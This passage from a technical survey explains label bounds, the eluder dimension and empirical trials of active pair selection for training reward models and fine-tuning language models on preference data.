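They also prove a lower bound, because any method that meets the goal for all possible weights must collect enough labels to distinguish the true weights from every alternative that reverses at least one pair. If no reward difference exceeds B, this takes at least 8κ_B·ρ*·log(1/(2.4δ)) labels on average, where κ_B is the value of p(1 − p) at a difference of B. The factor 8κ_B is 1.6 for B = 1 and 0.05 for B = 5, so the ρ* part of the upper bound is close to the best possible when reward differences are moderate. The d²/κ part has no counterpart in the lower bound.

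With 100 pairs, 15 features, differences of at most 1 and a 5% chance of failure, the formula for the warm-up requires more than 6 million labels. In a simulation of this size, Zhao and Jun used 75 warm-up labels instead. This practical version settled more pairs than five alternatives after both about 10,000 and 20,000 labels. But these totals average at least 100 labels per pair, each with a fresh random error, which real datasets rarely provide.

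### A greedy rule and its trials

Zhao and Jun also propose a simpler rule, which asks about the pair with the largest value of

half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated reward difference|

In the example with the two ranges, the first pair scores 2 − 3 = −1 and the second scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A positive score means the order is still in doubt.

To show the greedy rule's advantage, Zhao and Jun analyse a pool of d pairs that each depend on a separate feature. All the reward differences are 1 except one, which is smaller. If there are 100 pairs and the smallest difference is 0.1, that pair needs about 100 times as many labels as each of the others. A rule based only on the width of the intervals spreads its labels almost evenly, so every pair receives about as many as the hardest one needs. In total, that rule uses about 10,000 times as many labels as one easy pair needs, while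 the greedy rule uses about 199 times as many (99 + 100). They prove a bound for the greedy rule only in this example.

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on real preference data, adding 50 labels at a time and averaging over 50 random splits. On Anthropic's collection of comparisons about helpful and harmless answers and on the UltraFeedback dataset, the rule predicted new preferences better than random selection and four active methods. On a third dataset, Nectar, it was ahead early on, but a rule that picks the pair closest to a tie caught up. They show the reduction in labels as learning curves and don't give it as a percentage.

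They also used the fitted rewards to choose the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Two other reward models, acting as judges, gave higher average scores to the greedy rule's choices than to those of any of the five alternatives, though some differences were within the margin of error.

### Which rewards the theorem covers

The label bound applies to rewards that are weighted sums of features fixed in advance. The rewards in the real-data tests have this form, because the language model Gemma 2 computed the features and the learner trained only a final linear layer. But the theorem also assumes that labellers' preferences are linear in those features, which may not be true.

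Zhao and Jun's work doesn't cover reward models in which every layer is trained, because the features change during training and there is no fixed z for each pair. They used only synthetic data to test the algorithm that has a guarantee, and the greedy rule they used on real data has no general guarantee.

### The eluder dimension

A guarantee for other kinds of reward function needs a measure of complexity that doesn't rely on fixed features. One such measure is the eluder dimension, which Russo and Van Roy introduced in 2013. For a class of functions and a tolerance ε, an outcome x depends on earlier outcomes x₁, …, xₙ if the following holds for any two functions g and g′ in the class: whenever the sum of (g(xᵢ) − g′(xᵢ))² is at most ε², g(x) and g′(x) differ by at most ε. In other words, near agreement on the earlier outcomes implies near agreement on x. The eluder dimension is the length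 of the longest list in which no outcome depends on the ones before it. (Formally, the list may use any single tolerance of at least ε.)

Suppose one flat has a balcony, a second has a lift and a third has both. If utility is a weighted sum of the extras, any two functions that agree exactly on the first two flats must also agree on the third, so the dimension is 2. If the extras can interact, the third flat can have any utility regardless of the first two, so the dimension is 3. When the functions only have to agree approximately, small disagreements can add up, and the dimension for weighted sums of m features is of order m log(1/ε).

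### Asking only when plausible rewards disagree

Sekhari and colleagues use this measure for contextual bandits, problems in which a new context arrives in each round and the learner has to choose an action. For a language model, the context could be a prompt and the actions A possible answers. Their method works as follows:

1. Keep every reward function in the class that fits the earlier answers closely enough.
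2. For the new prompt, find the answer that each of these functions ranks first.
3. If they all rank the same answer first, use it without asking. Otherwise, ask a person to compare two of the top-ranked answers.

At first the method draws the two answers at random. Once its estimated total loss passes a limit, it draws answers with higher estimated rewards more often.

Let d be the eluder dimension of the class and Δ the smallest gap between the best answer and any other, over all prompts. Sekhari and colleagues summarise their result as requiring about d²/Δ² comparisons, however many prompts arrive. The full theorem gives A³β³d²/Δ², ignoring logarithms, where β measures how loosely a function may fit the earlier comparisons.

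For linear rewards with m features, β and d grow roughly in proportion to m, so the full bound is of order A³m⁵/Δ². With ten features, two answers per prompt and a gap of 0.1, the short version of the bound gives 10,000 questions and the full version gives 80 million. The earlier passive bound for well-spread pairs, m/ε², would give about 1,000 for an error of 0.1. However, the bound of Sekhari and colleagues holds even if an adversary chooses the prompts.

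β also has large constants. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with a million prompts and a 5% chance of failure, it is more than 3,700. One question can add at most 4 to the sum of squared differences that the method compares with β, so the method can't rule out any function until it has asked more than 900 questions.

The lower bound shows that, on some problems, any method with near-optimal worst-case regret must ask on the order of A/Δ² questions. The upper bound's dependence on Δ is therefore right, but its dependence on A and d may be much too pessimistic. A single prompt with two almost equally good answers also makes Δ tiny. A second theorem drops the assumption of a minimum gap, but its bound grows with the square of the number of prompts whose gap is small.

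### The eluder dimension of neural networks

The theorem formally covers neural networks, but their eluder dimension can be huge. A common building block is the ReLU neuron, which outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose we choose one of the 184,756 flats from the earlier example, each with ten out of twenty extras, and let s be the number of its extras that a given flat has. A single neuron that computes max(0, s − 9) outputs 1 for the chosen flat and 0 for every other flat.

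The neurons for the next flat and for any other flat still to come agree on all earlier flats but differ by 1 on the next one. Every flat except the last is therefore independent of the ones before it, so the eluder dimension is at least 184,755. This dimension grows exponentially with the number of extras, even for a network with one neuron, which makes the bound useless for such networks.

Reward models used in practice may need fewer questions than this, because the eluder dimension measures the worst order in which outcomes can arrive. For example, the class of threshold functions on the interval from 0 to 1 has an infinite eluder dimension, because if the outcomes arrive in the order 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the threshold can lie below all the earlier ones and still be on either side of the next. A learner that chooses its own questions can find the threshold by binary search.

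### What a fitted reward means

All these guarantees assume that the true reward function is in the class and that the noise model is correct. When choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the fit gives most weight to the pairs that appear most often. A learner that mostly queries near-ties will therefore fit near-ties best, possibly at the expense of the pairs that matter later.

Pukdee and colleagues used simulated choices to measure the effect of assuming the wrong noise model. With 131,072 comparisons, the average error in the predicted choice probabilities was 2.8 percentage points when the choices followed the Bradley-Terry model and 6.6 points when they didn't. The fitted rewards approached the same target in both cases, so most of the remaining error in the second case came from the wrong noise model rather than a lack of data.

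Their results also suggest when to distrust a Bradley-Terry model. The model can represent the preferences in a dataset exactly if the preferred and rejected answers to each prompt are drawn independently of each other. An answer's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the preferred answers to its frequency among the rejected ones. The answers aren't independent if someone produced each preferred answer by editing the rejected one, which is a reason to suspect the model but doesn't prove it wrong.

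Even with the right noise model, the compared pairs have to be connected. Suppose a prompt has answers A, B, C and D, and labellers compare only A with B and C with D. Adding 10 to the rewards of both C and D changes none of the predicted choices, so the data can't show whether C is better than A. Pukdee and colleagues define the connectivity of a dataset as the smallest value, over all pairs of reward functions f and g in the class, of

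average of (difference in f − difference in g)² over compared pairs / variance of f − g over test answers

In the example, the connectivity is 0. If 1% of the comparisons are between B and C, it rises to 0.04, and if all six pairs are equally common, it is 2.7. The bound on the mean squared error of the reward differences is inversely proportional to the connectivity, so the bound is 67 times as large in the 1% case as in the equal case. For linear rewards, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix of feature differences, which corresponds to the earlier requirement that pairs vary in every direction.

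The accuracy bound also depends on the margins (the sizes of the true reward differences), because a small error rarely reverses a large difference. To study both factors in practice, Pukdee and colleagues trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Training data | Margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
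| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with low connectivity did worst. However, the less connected of the two did slightly better than the other, Anthropic's, and four datasets that also differ in subject matter are not enough to isolate the effect of connectivity.

### Active and random selection at scale

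*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules on the roughly 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Thirty language models answered each prompt. A group of small networks estimated each answer's reward, and their disagreement served as the measure of uncertainty. Each rule then chose two answers per prompt, and a large language model judged which was better. The researchers used these pairs to train a new reward model and, separately, to fine-tune a language model directly. The table shows the gains over the untrained starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1.

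| Rule | Pair selected | Reward model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| InfoMax | Most uncertain comparison | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two answers that may be the best | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Reversed Thompson sampling | One that may be the best, one that may be the worst | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest plausible gap | +0.339 | +0.120 |

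Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference as significant if it is at least 0.02 for reward models or 0.008 for fine-tuned models. By that standard, asking about the most uncertain comparison didn't improve the reward model over random selection, and looking for the best answer made it worse. Only the last two rules, which Melikidze and colleagues introduced, were clearly better than random.

Active selection saved more labels for fine-tuning than for reward modeling. With the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs produced a better fine-tuned model than 60,000 random pairs. A reward model needed about 40,000 actively chosen pairs to match one trained on the complete dataset, which saves a third of the labels.

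Much of the gain may come from the large gaps in quality rather than from the learner's uncertainty. One rule always pairs a small model's answer with a large model's and assumes, without a label, that the large model's answer is better. It gave the best fine-tuned model (+0.137) but by far the worst reward model (+0.100). Having the judge score all 30 answers and pairing the best with the worst gave +0.318 for the reward model, close to DeltaUCB. The active rules find such pairs with only two scored answers per prompt.

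This need not contradict Zhao and Jun's preference for near-ties, because they want to order every pair in a pool correctly, whereas a benchmark measures performance on new answers. Answers with similar rewards also often have similar features, and such pairs reveal little about the weights. For a single weight w and a feature difference t, the Fisher information is t²p(1 − p). It is largest when the labeller prefers one answer about 92% of the time, which makes such pairs the best for estimating w.

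Choosing large predicted gaps doesn't always help, though. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that picks the prompts on which a language model's answers vary most, then the pairs with the largest predicted gap. The study used the labels to train the language model directly, collecting new answers from the model as training went on. Across four language models and several judges, active selection gave no consistent advantage over random pairs. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, one small model beat its earlier version 85% of the time after training on random pairs, but 66% after active selection.

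Oh and colleagues suggest that pairs of a model's own current answers are already informative, so selecting among them adds little. The candidates in the other trial came from 30 models of very different quality, so selection may help more there. Oh and colleagues tested only one active selection rule, with three runs per setting and models of at most 7 billion parameters, and they did not train reward models. Automated judges supplied the labels in both trials, so neither measured how many human labels active selection would save.

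Active selection did make training more stable in one case. When the small model Gemma-2B trained on random pairs, its accuracy on general tests fell by about 10 percentage points on average under two of the judges, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, its accuracy hardly changed. The judges' scores didn't reveal such failures. In one run, the model ended up giving only empty answers, yet the judge preferred it to its earlier version more than 70% of the time.

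Each cycle of selection and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random pairs. The extra time could be worthwhile when specialists supply the labels, but only if active selection reduces the number of labels needed. It didn't do so consistently in this trial.
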